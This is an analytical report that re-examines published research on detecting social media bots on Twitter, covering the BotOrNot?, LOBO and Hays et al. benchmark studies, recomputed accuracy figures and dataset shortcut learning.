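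BotOrNot? caught 95% of the Amazon bots. Cresci and colleagues nonetheless call its results "rather unsatisfactory" on both test sets and count it among the established detectors that largely failed. Its F1 on the Amazon test set was 0.761, while two detectors that look for similarities among accounts scored 0.923. However, the published figures for BotOrNot? have problems, and correcting them changes the assessment of its performance.

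### Checking the published figures

Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, so it has to lie between them. For BotOrNot? on the Amazon test set, the paper reports a recall of 0.950, a specificity of 0.981 and an accuracy of 0.922. The accuracy is lower than both, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The correct specificity is 0.918, which can be calculated from the rest of the row. Among 1,000 accounts, an accuracy of 0.922 means 78 errors. If B of the accounts are bots, a recall of 0.950 means the detector catches 0.95B and misses 0.05B. The printed precision of 0.635 means there are 0.365 / 0.635 false alarms for every bot caught, or about 0.546B in total. Misses and false alarms together make 0.596B, which must equal 78, so B is about 131. Of the other 869 accounts, which are genuine, about 71 are false alarms, or 8.2%.

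The specificity printed for BotOrNot? on the politician's test set is also 0.918. Swapping the last two digits gives 0.981, so the likely explanation is a typo.

The calculation shows something more important, which is that only 13% of the accounts in this test were bots. The paper describes both test sets as half bots. The row for the politician's bots has the same problem. The number of bots per genuine account is

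(precision / (1 − precision)) × ((1 − specificity) / recall)

which for the politician's test set is (0.471 / 0.529) × (0.082 / 0.208) = 0.35, or 26% bots. Both proportions are roughly what one would get by sending BotOrNot? every bot in the group along with some 3,000 genuine accounts. The crowd's rows come from uneven samples too, with 26% and 22% bots.

F1 falls when bots make up a smaller share of the test accounts, so the published scores understate how well BotOrNot? and the crowd performed relative to detectors tested on equal numbers of bots and humans. Recall and specificity are enough to recompute F1 for an even split.

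| Judge | Bots | Recall | Specificity | Bots in the sample | Published F1 | F1 at equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' detector | Politician's | 0.170 | 0.860 | 51% | 0.261 | 0.26 |
| Yang and colleagues' detector | Amazon | 0.409 | 0.848 | 50% | 0.524 | 0.52 |
| BotOrNot? | Politician's | 0.208 | 0.918 | 26% | 0.288 | 0.32 |
| BotOrNot? | Amazon | 0.950 | 0.918 (corrected) | 13% | 0.761 | 0.93 |
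| Crowd | Politician's | 0.080 | 0.921 | 26% | 0.123 | 0.14 |
| Crowd | Amazon | 0.509 | 0.921 | 22% | 0.570 | 0.64 |

The correction makes little difference on the politician's bots, where BotOrNot? still fails. Its F1 on the Amazon bots rises to 0.93, level with the two best detectors in the benchmark. So a feature-based detector trained on accounts from 2011 or earlier found one of the supposedly undetectable groups about as well as anything available.

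The two groups of bots are of similar age, and BotOrNot? used the same classifier for both, so the gap between 21% and 95% must come mostly from how the bots behaved. The Amazon bots pushed links at people, much like the "content polluters" in the honeypot data used to train BotOrNot?. The politician's bots were used only to retweet him, and nothing in that training data resembled this behavior.

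A mismatch with the training data also affects the results for Yang and colleagues' detector. Yang and colleagues did not count ordinary advertisers as spammers, so some of their 20,000 non-spammers were probably advertisers. By their definition, a bot that links to ordinary Amazon products is not a spammer, and the detector is correct not to flag it. The 274 Amazon bots it missed in Cresci and colleagues' test are therefore only partly a sign that it had become outdated, because it was never trained to detect such bots.

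### The people it flagged

Besides missing bots, Yang and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged genuine accounts far more often than it had in their own tests, where the rate was 0.4%. *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2016) gives the raw counts for the same tests. The detector wrongly flagged 131 of 942 genuine accounts (13.9%) in the politician's test set and 71 of 468 (15.2%) in the Amazon one.

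Part of the difference could come from the proportion of spammers in the training data. Yang and colleagues usually used about ten other accounts for every spammer. When they tried equal numbers, the false positive rate rose to 5.3%, because a classifier trained on a higher proportion of spammers labels more accounts as spammers. But even 5.3% is little more than a third of the rate Cresci and colleagues found.

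On the politician's test set, the detector flagged 17% of the bots and 14% of the people. At those rates, if 5% of a platform's accounts were bots of this kind, about 6% of the accounts it flagged would be bots, hardly better than picking accounts at random.

Bot operators can't have caused the detector to mistake people for bots. They can change their own accounts, but the false positive rate depends only on the trained classifier and the features of genuine accounts. There are at least three other possible causes.

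Ordinary users may have come to look more like the spammers in the training data. Yang and colleagues published their first results in 2011, and Cresci and colleagues collected their accounts after the 2014 election. In the meantime, ordinary users may have started to tweet more, follow more strangers or use more automatic tools.

The samples of people also differed. Yang and colleagues drew their non-spammers at random from a large crawl. The people in the later sample had all answered a stranger's question, and they averaged about 2,400 tweets and nearly 1,400 followers. Such active users may be rare in the older data.

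The rebuilt detector may also have measured its features differently. Yang and colleagues collected only the 40 most recent tweets of each account, while Cresci and colleagues collected up to 3,200. If Cresci and colleagues computed the features from these longer histories, then features such as the similarity of an account's tweets would no longer be on the scale that the classifier had learned. Network features such as betweenness centrality can also shift, because they depend on which other accounts a crawl includes. These measurement differences can reduce a detector's accuracy even if neither bots nor people change.

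Cresci and colleagues don't try to separate these possibilities. Whenever they discuss the detector, they focus on its low recall, which they take as support for the claim that the new bots are exceptionally hard to detect one at a time. They add that the bots "did not evolve in the way that Yang et al. imagined". That may be true, but a detector that also mistakes one person in seven for a bot would probably have done badly on almost any new data, so its low recall is weak evidence about how the bots evolved.

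### Three waves of bots

In his 2020 review, Cresci places these results in a history of three waves. Until around 2011, bots were simple, with few connections, few posts and obvious signs of automation. The second wave, which Yang and colleagues studied, had more connections and more detailed profiles, and no longer repeated the same message. But these bots often followed one another, which exposed them as a group. The third wave, from 2016 onwards, had stolen names and pictures, many real followers and a few malicious messages among many neutral ones. In his account, each new wave was a response to the detectors that had caught the previous one. He calls the failure of Yang and colleagues' detector "anecdotal evidence" of this, and cites the crowd test and Twitter's removals as quantitative evidence.

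The third wave supposedly began in 2016, which fits the publication dates of the papers describing these bots better than the dates of the bots themselves. The politician's bots were at work in 2014, and their accounts were opened on average in 2012. The Amazon accounts were opened on average in 2011, when the first wave was supposedly just ending and Yang and colleagues published the first version of their paper.

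The traditional spambots are also not consistently older than the social ones. The scam-link bots date on average from 2014, later than both the politician's and the Amazon bots. One of the two groups of job-offer bots in the crowd test dates from 2013 and the other from 2009. Crude and sophisticated bots evidently existed at the same time, and comparing "older" with "newer" bots in these data also means comparing kinds of bot with different purposes.

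There is some room for doubt here, because the Rome firm may have bought or reused old accounts. An account opened in 2012 could well have behaved in 2014 in a way that no bot had in 2012. But this doubt doesn't apply to the scam-link bots, which can't have been crude before 2014 if most of them didn't exist yet.

Confusing a bot's age with its kind matters most for the removal figures. Cresci writes that platforms removed only 5% of newer bots but 60% of older ones. In the 2017 data, Twitter or the owners had removed 185 of the 4,918 social spambots, or 4%, which is close to Cresci's 5%. Reaching 60% requires pooling Yang and colleagues' spammers, the scam-link bots and the bought fake followers, of which 2,710 out of 4,451 were gone. Three quarters of that pool are fake followers, whose accounts date on average from 2012, the same year as the politician's bots. Without the fake followers,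 the share removed falls to 19%, and nearly half of those removals are scam-link bots from 2014. Only Yang and colleagues' spammers are clearly older than all three groups of social spambots. They did disappear more often than the social spambots, but the difference is only between 11% and 4%.

The bots' tweets also support the case for adaptation. Both the politician's and the Amazon bots hid their real business among harmless tweets, a tactic Yang and colleagues had seen in the spammer who quoted Vince Lombardi, and the politician's bots did it much more thoroughly. They may have done this to evade detectors, but a bot with a pleasant photo and a daily quotation also attracts real followers, and the politician needed followers to pass his tweets on to. To tell which reason mattered more, we would need data on one operator's bots before and after a detector began to catch them. Cresci and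 colleagues observed three operations with different aims, each only once.

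## How do detectors do on kinds of bot they have never seen?

The politician's bots were newer than the spammers on which Yang and colleagues trained their detector and had a different purpose, so the detector's failure to catch them doesn't show which difference mattered more. In *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) isolated the effect of testing on an unfamiliar kind of bot. They assembled many kinds, trained a classifier on all but one, and counted how many bots of the missing kind it caught. LOBO stands for "leave one botnet out", where a botnet is a group of bots that one operator runs for one purpose.

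### The accounts and the features

The collection holds over 1.5 million bots in about 20 classes, but three classes make up 99% of it. The largest, with 700,000 accounts, comes from DeBot, a service that flags accounts whose tweets are suspiciously synchronised. The second consists of 500,000 "Bursty" bots, which had no followers and followed nobody. Each posted a few tweets linking to blacklisted sites just after its creation, then stopped tweeting. The third is a botnet of 357,000 accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. According to Echeverria and Zhou (2017), in *The 'Star Wars' botnet with >350k Twitter bots*, a single "botmaster" created and controlled them all.

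The other classes have between 1 and 3,320 accounts each. Many contain the surviving accounts from the study by Cresci and colleagues, including all three groups of social spambots, several groups of traditional spambots and the bought fake followers. The rest are bots caught with honeypots, bots labelled by hand, and two groups that attacked the journalists Brian Krebs and Ben Nimmo in August 2017.

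To find genuine accounts, Echeverría and colleagues started from one real user and collected the accounts that user followed, then the accounts those followed, and so on for up to four steps. This gave them over a million English-speaking accounts. They checked the first step by hand and assumed that real people seldom follow bots.

They described each account with 30 features. Some come from the profile, such as the number of followers, the length of the username and the time between the account's creation and its last tweet. Others come from its tweets, such as links per tweet and how much the wording varies between tweets. They left out network features because Twitter limited how quickly outsiders could download follower lists.

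### How the test works

In the first version of the test, Echeverría and colleagues used about 105,000 bots and an equal number of people. They took up to 30,000 bots from each of the three big classes and all the bots from the other classes. They trained five standard algorithms on 70% of the accounts and tested them on the rest. The best one was 97.84% accurate. It wrongly flagged 344 of 31,505 people (1.1%) as bots and missed 1,010 of 31,162 bots (3.2%).

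This is a conventional held-out test, and the score is as high as those in many published papers. About six in seven of the bots came from the three big classes, however, so a classifier could score this well while missing many bots from the small ones. The second version gives each class equal weight:

1. Draw 500 bots at random from each class that has more than 500, and an equal number of people.
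2. Put 70% of these accounts in a training set and the rest in a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set, with every class present, and measure its accuracy on the test set.
4. Choose one class as the target and remove all its bots from the training set.
5. Train a new classifier on what is left.
6. Test the new classifier on the target class.
7. Repeat all this 100 times with fresh random draws and average the results, then do the same for every other class.

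The sixth step involves only bots, so the "accuracy" that Echeverría and colleagues report for an unseen class is its recall.

### Which bots the classifier missed

The last column of the published table for the first version is mislabelled. Its heading describes the gain from adding the target class to the training data, but the numbers must be the recall on unseen bots. They fit tests on every account in a class, since 92.31% is 24 out of 26 and 69.70% is 23 out of 33. The column before it gives the class of 33 a score of 80%, or 8 out of 10, which fits a test on the 30% held back from a classifier trained on the rest.

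On this reading, the classifier caught 86% of the bots in an average class when that class was in the training data, and 58% when it wasn't. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 54.88%, perhaps from an earlier run.) The second version gave nearly the same result, with 93.93% accuracy on the mixed test set and 57.51% average recall on unseen classes.

The average hides very large differences between classes. The table shows recall for each of the 13 classes in the second version when Echeverría and colleagues included 0, 8, 32 or 256 bots of that class in the training data.

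| Class of bots | None | 8 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty bots | 98% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Attackers of a journalist, smaller group | 90% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Fake followers from one shop | 89% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Fake followers from all three shops | 87% | 87% | 88% | 91% |
| Accounts flagged by DeBot | 85% | 87% | 88% | 93% |
| Attackers of a journalist, larger group | 78% | 80% | 81% | 84% |
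| Hand-labelled bots with about 100,000 followers | 66% | 67% | 74% | 95% |
| Star Wars bots | 62% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Politician's bots | 49% | 80% | 89% | 96% |
| Honeypot bots | 39% | 37% | 43% | 70% |
| Yang and colleagues' spammers | 2.19% | 11% | 49% | 82% |
| Job-offer bots | 1.97% | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Talnts bots | 0.71% | 72% | 95% | 98% |

The class names in this table correct two apparent errors in the paper. The paper's text describes the class at 0.71% as the politician's retweeters, but that class has 3,320 accounts and the politician had fewer than 1,000 bots, so it must be the bots that promoted the Talnts app. The results also label the honeypot bots and the two groups of attackers with letters that don't match the list of datasets. The letters seem to be off by one place, because the same three classes scored 47%, 65% and 79%, in the same order, in the paper's first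 version.

Echeverría and colleagues are too harsh in calling the average "almost as bad as random". A coin toss would catch half the bots but also flag half the people, whereas their classifier flagged about 1% of people in the first version. For the worst classes, though, the description is too mild. In the first version, the classifier trained without Talnts bots flagged 12 of the 3,320 (0.36%), a third of the rate at which the fully trained classifier flagged real people.

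A classifier can miss new kinds of bot because it learns only what separates the bots in its training data from people. Suppose every bot in that data either has almost no followers or repeats the same tweet, and no human account fits either description. The classifier can then separate the two groups perfectly using those two features, so it need not learn any others. It would label a new bot with a few hundred followers and varied tweets as human, however odd the bot was in other ways.

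A classifier can catch one group of bots and miss another that has the same purpose. The collection has two groups of bots that did nothing but tweet job offers. In the first version, when each group was left out of the training data in turn, the classifier caught 93% of one but only 2% of the other. The difference in activity may be the reason, since Cresci and colleagues report an average of about 13,400 tweets per account in the first group and about 120 in the second. Training on the busy group evidently did little to help the classifier detect the quiet one.

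These differences don't appear in conventional tests. When Echeverría and colleagues trained and tested a classifier to tell one class of bots from people, its accuracy was between 91% and 99.8% for every class, including those it missed almost completely when they were absent from its training data. The more accurate detector in conventional tests can also do worse on unfamiliar accounts. *TwiBot-22* (2022) compared the LOBO classifier with GAT, a neural network that also uses the links between accounts. GAT was more accurate in conventional tests on two benchmarks, by 5.9% and 3.8%, but did worse on average when both were trained on one community of users and tested on another.

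### How few labelled bots were enough

Echeverría and colleagues tested how quickly a classifier could learn a new class of bot. They moved some bots of that class into the training data, starting with 2 and going up to 256, then retrained the classifier and measured its recall on the rest of the class. They repeated the process 50 times with different bots.

Recall on the Talnts bots rose from 0.8% with no examples to 21% with four, 72% with eight and 95% with 32. Recall on the job-offer bots rose even faster, from 4% to 52% with four examples. (These starting points differ slightly from the table's first column because they come from a separate run.) Recall on the honeypot bots reached only 43% after 32 examples and 70% after 256. The paper's text says the honeypot bots hardly improved, but it seems to be referring to a rise from 80% to 84% that probably belongs to the larger group of attackers.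 Either way, a handful of examples improved recall only slightly for several classes.

How quickly the classifier learned a class of bots seems to depend on how many operators were behind it, and has little to do with how sophisticated the bots were. After eight examples, it caught 72% of the Talnts bots, which are "social", the more sophisticated type in Cresci and colleagues' scheme, but 11% of the "traditional" spammers that Yang and colleagues collected. The Talnts, job-offer and Star Wars bots each seem to be the work of a single operation, so a few examples show what the rest look like. Yang and colleagues found their spammers by looking for malicious links across a large crawl, and a honeypot catches whichever bots happen to contact it. Both methods mix bots from different operators, so a few examples show little about the rest. On Echeverría and colleagues' map, which places accounts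 with similar features close together, the Star Wars and Bursty bots form their own clusters, while the honeypot bots lie among the human accounts.

The LOBO classifier examines accounts one at a time, using 30 simple features, and it detected social spambots well once its training data included some. When trained on all classes, it caught 98% of the Talnts bots and 92% of the politician's bots in the held-out test, while flagging about 1% of people. This casts doubt on the claim that social spambots look like people when examined one at a time. Cresci and colleagues reasoned that, if the claim were true, supervised classifiers would be intrinsically worse at finding these bots than methods that compare accounts with each other. Yang and colleagues' detector was probably held back more by a lack of the right training examples than by its inability to compare accounts.

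However, finding the first 32 examples to label is hard for someone who doesn't already know where to look. Cresci and colleagues identified these bots by comparing accounts with one another, and the crowd workers who later judged some of them one at a time missed three quarters.

Echeverría and colleagues may also have made the learning too easy by including each account's ID number among their 30 features. Twitter assigned these numbers roughly in the order accounts were created. The Star Wars bots' numbers all fall within one range, so a classifier that has seen a few of the bots can catch the rest by flagging that range. This would work for any botnet created in bulk, but it would also flag people who joined in the same weeks, and it would miss the operator's next batch.

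### Unlikeness without adaptation

Echeverría and colleagues collected every bot before they trained the LOBO classifier, so bot operators had no chance to respond to it. Its recall on the Talnts bots was 98% when the training data included some of them and 0.36% when it included none, with nothing else changed. So a detector can fail on new bots even if nobody is trying to evade it, as long as those bots differ from the old ones in the features it relies on.

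The dates also count against bot evolution as the explanation. A classifier trained on bots from 2012, 2014 and later had a recall of only 1.97% on the job-offer bots and 2.19% on Yang and colleagues' spammers, and both groups date on average from 2009. If bots had simply become harder to detect over time, a classifier trained on later bots should have detected these older, cruder ones easily.

A drop in accuracy on new bots is not by itself evidence that operators changed their bots to evade detectors, since LOBO produced equally large drops using only old data. Some operators may still have made their bots unlike older ones for that reason.

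*Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) found a similar pattern when it tested versions of Botometer's method on datasets kept out of training. Accuracy was generally lower than on familiar data, but the models did better on new human accounts than on new bots. Among new bots, they did better on those that resembled old ones, such as spam bots. Botometer's scores on the LOBO classes were as uneven as the LOBO classifier's.

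### Does the collapse depend on the features?

Reubold, Escher and colleagues (2022), in *How to Protect the Public Opinion Against New Types of Bots?*, repeated the leave-one-botnet-out test on 20 of the classes with a different detector. They kept only 33 features, all describing behaviour, and dropped those they thought would capture quirks of particular botnets, such as username length. Two neural networks processed these features. A language model trained on English tweets converted the tweets into lists of numbers, which a third network processed. A final network combined the outputs of the three.

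This detector's average recall on unseen classes was 86%. It caught 99% of the Talnts bots, all of the job-offer bots and 85% of Yang and colleagues' spammers, the three classes that the LOBO classifier had missed almost entirely. These bots evidently shared some behaviour and wording with other bots, despite having little in common with them in follower counts and username lengths, so whether a class is "unlike" the others depends partly on what the detector measures.

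Reubold and colleagues compare their average accuracy of 0.886 with 0.565 for the LOBO classifier, but the comparison is not entirely fair because their test sets were half people, whereas the LOBO figure counts only bots. A detector that flagged nobody would score 0.5 on their measure and zero on the other. If the LOBO classifier correctly classified 94% of people, which is roughly its accuracy on the balanced data, it would score about 0.75 on an even mixture of people and bots. That is better than the 0.719 that Reubold and colleagues' own network scored from behavioural features without the text, so most of the real improvement seems to come from using the text of the tweets.

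Their detector also wrongly flagged about 8% of people, a rate implied by its average accuracy and recall. On a platform where 5% of accounts were bots, only about a third of the accounts it flagged would be bots. Its recall was 62% on fake followers from one shop and 61% on the larger group of attackers, both lower than the LOBO classifier's.

### What the test leaves out

Some of the classes overlap. The class of fake followers from all three shops has 721 accounts, exactly the sum of the three shops' separate classes (33, 64 and 624). When Echeverría and colleagues left out the combined class, many of the same accounts apparently stayed in the training data under the separate shops' classes. When they left out the largest shop, its accounts apparently stayed in the combined class. The classifier's recall on these two classes was high, at 87% and 89%, and without them its average recall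 on unseen classes falls from 57.5% to 52%. The DeBot class is the output of another detector, so it could also contain bots from any of the other botnets.

The test also can't show whether detectors do worse on later bots than on earlier ones they haven't seen, because it treats a botnet from 2009 and one from 2017 as equally new. Testing on more recent bots doesn't isolate the effect of time either if those bots are also of a different kind. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on profile data from 13 datasets and tested it on two later ones. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 for bots and the F1 for people, was 60% on the first and 23% on the second, whose bots run on large language models. The bots in the second dataset were both newer than those in the training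 data and unlike any of them.

The genuine accounts are the weakest part of the design. They all come from a crawl that started at a single user, and the assumption that real people seldom follow bots is doubtful for social spambots, since most of the followers of the politician's bots were real people. The crawl also made the classifier's task easier. It reached each account through a follower, so every genuine account had at least one, while the Bursty bots had none. A classifier could therefore catch nearly all the Bursty bots, whether or not it had trained on them, by flagging accounts with no followers, but this rule would also flag every real person who had just joined Twitter and had no followers yet. Although Echeverría and colleagues left out one kind of bot after another, they never left out a kind of person, so the 1.1% false positive rate holds only for people found by the same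 crawl.

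## Do benchmark datasets capture bots, or the way the accounts were collected?

Because of how the LOBO collection was crawled, one simple rule could catch nearly all the Bursty bots. Hays and colleagues found rules this simple for almost all the benchmark datasets that most published detectors use.

Walsh reports in *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems* that the researchers originally wanted to study harmful information on Twitter and first needed to separate people from bots. They downloaded a public dataset, ran an off-the-shelf algorithm and got 99% accuracy on the first attempt. "We assumed we'd done something wrong," one of them told Walsh. A second dataset gave similar results.

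### Classifying accounts with four questions or fewer

Eleven of the datasets that Hays and colleagues examined contain both bots and people. Researchers still rely on them. Hays and colleagues found 58 papers that used at least one, 26 of them published since 2020.

For each dataset, Hays and colleagues trained a decision tree that classified each account using at most four yes/no questions. The tree used only the kinds of features that the best published model had used on that dataset. If a shallower tree did about as well as a deeper one, they reported the shallower tree. In the table, the best published accuracy is the tree's accuracy plus the gap they report.

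| Dataset | Questions per account (at most) | Tree's accuracy | Best published accuracy | Tree's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| yang-2013 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| pan-2019 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
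| feedback-2019 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| stock-2018 | 3 | 0.80 | none found | 0.80 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

This report has already discussed several of these datasets under other descriptions. The cresci-2017 dataset consists of the bots and genuine accounts from *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, yang-2013 includes the spammers that Yang and colleagues identified by their links, and caverlee-2011 includes the accounts that Lee and colleagues collected with honeypots.

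On seven of the ten datasets with a published accuracy, the tree comes within five points of the best. Accuracy overstates how well the trees do on two of these. In yang-2013, 91% of the accounts are genuine, so a program that labeled every account human would be 91% accurate. Judging by its other scores, the tree missed about four spammers in ten. A tree trained on equal numbers of spammers and other accounts came within 3% of the best F1. In feedback-2019, which consists of accounts that Botometer's users had reported as misclassified, the tree's F1 is 15 points behind the best. On cresci-2015, cresci-2017 and pan-2019, though, the trees are nearly as good as the best models on F1 too.

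The tree did worst on rtbust-2019, where the best model uses the time between an account's retweets. Hays and colleagues had no data on this timing. They point out that the dataset's creators identified its bots by suspicious retweet timing, so the best model probably does well there for much the same reason that the trees do well elsewhere.

A simple rule can work even when the data is good. If bots differed from people in one obvious way, a single question would be enough to tell them apart, and it would keep working on new accounts. To find out whether the trees had learned such rules, Hays and colleagues examined the trees' splits and then tested classifiers on datasets they weren't trained on.

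### What the trees asked

For cresci-2017, one of the best questions was whether the account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". Classifying accounts that had as human and the rest as bots was right 98% of the time. After training the tree, Hays and colleagues looked up several of the genuine accounts on Twitter. Each had tweeted the word, and an automated account had then replied to ask for more information. The genuine accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter.

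The "simple questions" these people answered were therefore about earthquakes. Cresci and colleagues described the accounts as a random sample, but the accounts belonged to people who had tweeted about one subject in English and then replied to a stranger. Applied to all of Twitter, the rule would be useless because it would flag everyone who had never mentioned an earthquake. The 2017 false positive rates for BotOrNot?, the crowd workers, and Yang and colleagues' detector were measured on the same genuine accounts, so they hold only for this unusual group.

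A second question, whether the account had liked more than 16 tweets, worked equally well on cresci-2017. This one may reflect a real difference between bots and humans, since operators had little reason to make their bots like tweets. But even if the difference isn't a result of how the accounts were collected, operators could easily evade the rule by having each bot like 17 tweets.

A decision tree that split accounts by whether they were created after 27 November 2009 and whether they followed more than 508 others scored 0.91 on caverlee-2011. Lee and colleagues began running their honeypots at the end of December 2009. Spam accounts don't last long on Twitter, and few of those they caught were more than a month old when the honeypots started. The people in the dataset had joined at any time. The cut-off date depends on when the researchers collected the accounts, and anyone who joined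 Twitter after that date falls on the bots' side of it.

For twibot-2020, the single question was whether Twitter had verified the account. This came about through the way Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) built the dataset, which they describe in *TwiBot-20*. They started from 40 seed users in politics, business, entertainment and sport, many of them famous, and followed the links between accounts outwards for three steps. Five paid annotators judged each account, but the researchers labelled every verified account as genuine whatever the annotators thought. They also discarded accounts on which they couldn't reach agreement, but only unverified ones.

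The tree's scores are exactly what one would get by flagging every account without a badge, if about 60% of the people in the dataset had the badge and none of the bots did. This rule would catch every bot but also flag every person without a badge. Badges are also unevenly spread between people and bots in Katyal's corpus, though less so.

Researchers in other fields call this shortcut learning, where a model learns a rule that works on the benchmark but fails when the data change. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found that fake news and sarcasm detectors relied on text length in this way, and recommends testing such models on at least one other dataset. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a fake-news dataset with deliberately crude models that use only an article's metadata. If these models do well, the benchmark needs examining. The shallow trees test bot datasets in the same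 way.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Hays and colleagues then trained a random forest on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. They left out pan-2019, which largely repeats accounts from other datasets. The forests used only four features, which nearly every dataset includes: the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets, and lists to which other users had added the account. They also trained forests on nine datasets together and tested them on the tenth.

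The LOBO test changed the bots but kept the same people, while here both changed. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. The middle column averages the nine published results for each test dataset.

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on one other dataset (average) | Trained on the nine others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2015 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
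| cresci-2017 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| caverlee-2011 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| yang-2013 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| stock-2018 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| twibot-2020 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| feedback-2019 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Of the 90 results from training on one dataset and testing on another, 65 are 0.60 or lower, and 16 are below 0.5. A result well below 0.5 means that the bots in one dataset resemble the people in the other. For example, the forest trained on rtbust-2019 scored 0.35 on yang-2013.

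Adding datasets helped only when the test set was closely related to some of the training sets. Scores were well above 0.7 on three of the datasets when they were left out of training, which Hays and colleagues attribute to accounts that the datasets share and to the habits of research groups that built more than one. For example, the fake followers in cresci-2015 are also in cresci-2017. But overlap doesn't explain everything, because some of what a classifier learns about one set of bots does carry over to others. The forest trained on the 2011 honeypot accounts scored 0.80 on cresci-2017 and 0.82 on cresci-2015, which another team collected by other means several years later.

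The forest failed in opposite ways on different datasets. The scores for yang-2013 imply that the forest trained on the other nine datasets caught nearly all the spammers but also flagged about three quarters of the genuine accounts. The scores for gilani-2017 imply that the forest flagged few genuine accounts but caught only about one bot in seven. Bots that evade detection could explain the low detection rate on gilani-2017, but not the many genuine accounts flagged in yang-2013.

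The collapse probably looks worse than it is, and one reason is that four simple counts describe an account poorly. Reubold and colleagues caught most bots of unfamiliar kinds once they added the text of the tweets. Hays and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they used every feature that both datasets in a pair shared, but many of the datasets contain no tweets.

The second is the proportion of bots in the training data. In yang-2013 only one account in eleven is a spammer, so a forest trained on it will classify most accounts as human. That alone would be expected to produce an average of about 0.54 on the other datasets, which is what the forest gets. The forest might still give bots higher scores than people, in which case a different cut-off would improve its balanced accuracy. The AUC would measure how often a bot scores higher than a person.

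### Bots of the same type from different datasets

A random forest trained on fake followers might fail on spammers because the two are different kinds of bot. Botometer's developers had responded by training a separate classifier for each type. Hays and colleagues grouped the bots the same way and found that shallow decision trees could separate each type from people, with accuracies from 0.73 for financial bots to 1.00 for a very small group of political bots.

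They then trained trees to tell which dataset a bot of a given type had come from. One question was enough to tell the two datasets of fake followers apart with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. With the seven datasets of spammers, guessing would give 0.14, and the tree reached 0.75. If those datasets were all samples of the same population of spammers, no classifier could have done much better than guessing.

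Hays and colleagues conclude that each dataset covers a narrow part of the range of bots, and that its contents depend heavily on how researchers collected it. The first claim is well supported. The second is less certain, because bots from different operators would also be easy to tell apart, however carefully researchers collected them. For example, one cue in the spammer tree was that the Roman politician's bots tweeted in Italian, which they did because the election was in Rome. The researchers' choices determined which bots entered the dataset, but not what language those bots used.

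A tree could also identify which of six datasets a genuine account came from, with a balanced accuracy of 0.43, against 0.17 for guessing. No bot operator controls these accounts, so the differences between the datasets must come from when, where and how the researchers found the accounts.

### The reply from the datasets' creators

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues responded within months in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). Several of them had built the cresci-2015 and cresci-2017 datasets. A revised version, published in a journal in 2025, added two of Botometer's developers, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, as co-authors and extended the criticism to other sceptics of bot research. Cresci and colleagues make five main objections.

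Leakage happens when a model learns from information that it won't have when it is used. Cresci and colleagues say that Hays and colleagues knew which keyword had been used to collect the genuine accounts and gave it to the decision tree as its only information. According to the paper by Hays and colleagues, however, the tree's features included every word in the tweets, the training algorithm picked "earthquake", and the researchers found out why only afterwards. The word's link to genuine accounts is a coincidence of the sample, but using the word isn't leakage, because anyone can check whether a new account has tweeted it.

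The verified badge is a better example, and the revised version concentrates on it. The creators of TwiBot-20 used the badge to assign labels, so a model that takes the badge as input gets part of the label directly. But the leak is in the dataset, and the published models could use it too, because Hays and colleagues gave their trees only the kinds of features that those models had used. The objection therefore weakens the scores on TwiBot-20 more than it weakens the argument of Hays and colleagues.

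Cresci and colleagues add that unsupervised detectors, which learn without labels, avoid leakage by design, but this is true only of training, not of testing. One of their two examples is the retweet-timing model for rtbust-2019, a dataset whose bots, according to Hays and colleagues, had been chosen for their retweet timing.

Cresci and colleagues think it is wrong to compare the trees with general models, because each tree suits one dataset and would be a terrible detector anywhere else. Hays and colleagues agree that the trees are useless as detectors, but they were asking how much a high benchmark score is worth. The comparison is reasonable for that purpose, since the best scores also come from models that researchers trained and tested on accounts from a single dataset.

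Cresci and colleagues call it safe to assume that the published models generalise better than the trees, because the models don't exploit spurious correlations. Whether they exploit such correlations is the point in dispute. The best model on cresci-2017 was a neural network that read the tweets, and it could have learned the word "earthquake" as easily as the tree did, but Hays and colleagues didn't show that it had. They trained their own random forests for the tests across datasets, so their results don't show how the published models would have done.

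The eleven datasets date from 2011 to 2020, and Cresci and colleagues doubt that researchers can learn much about present-day bots from accounts around ten years old. But researchers were still training and testing detectors on these accounts. Eight of the nine datasets on which *TwiBot-22* compares 35 detectors are among the eleven, and Cresci and colleagues complain that many new detectors rely partly on obsolete data. The more comprehensive and recent alternative they cite also seems to be TwiBot-20, which Hays and colleagues had included and in which a badge separates most people from bots.

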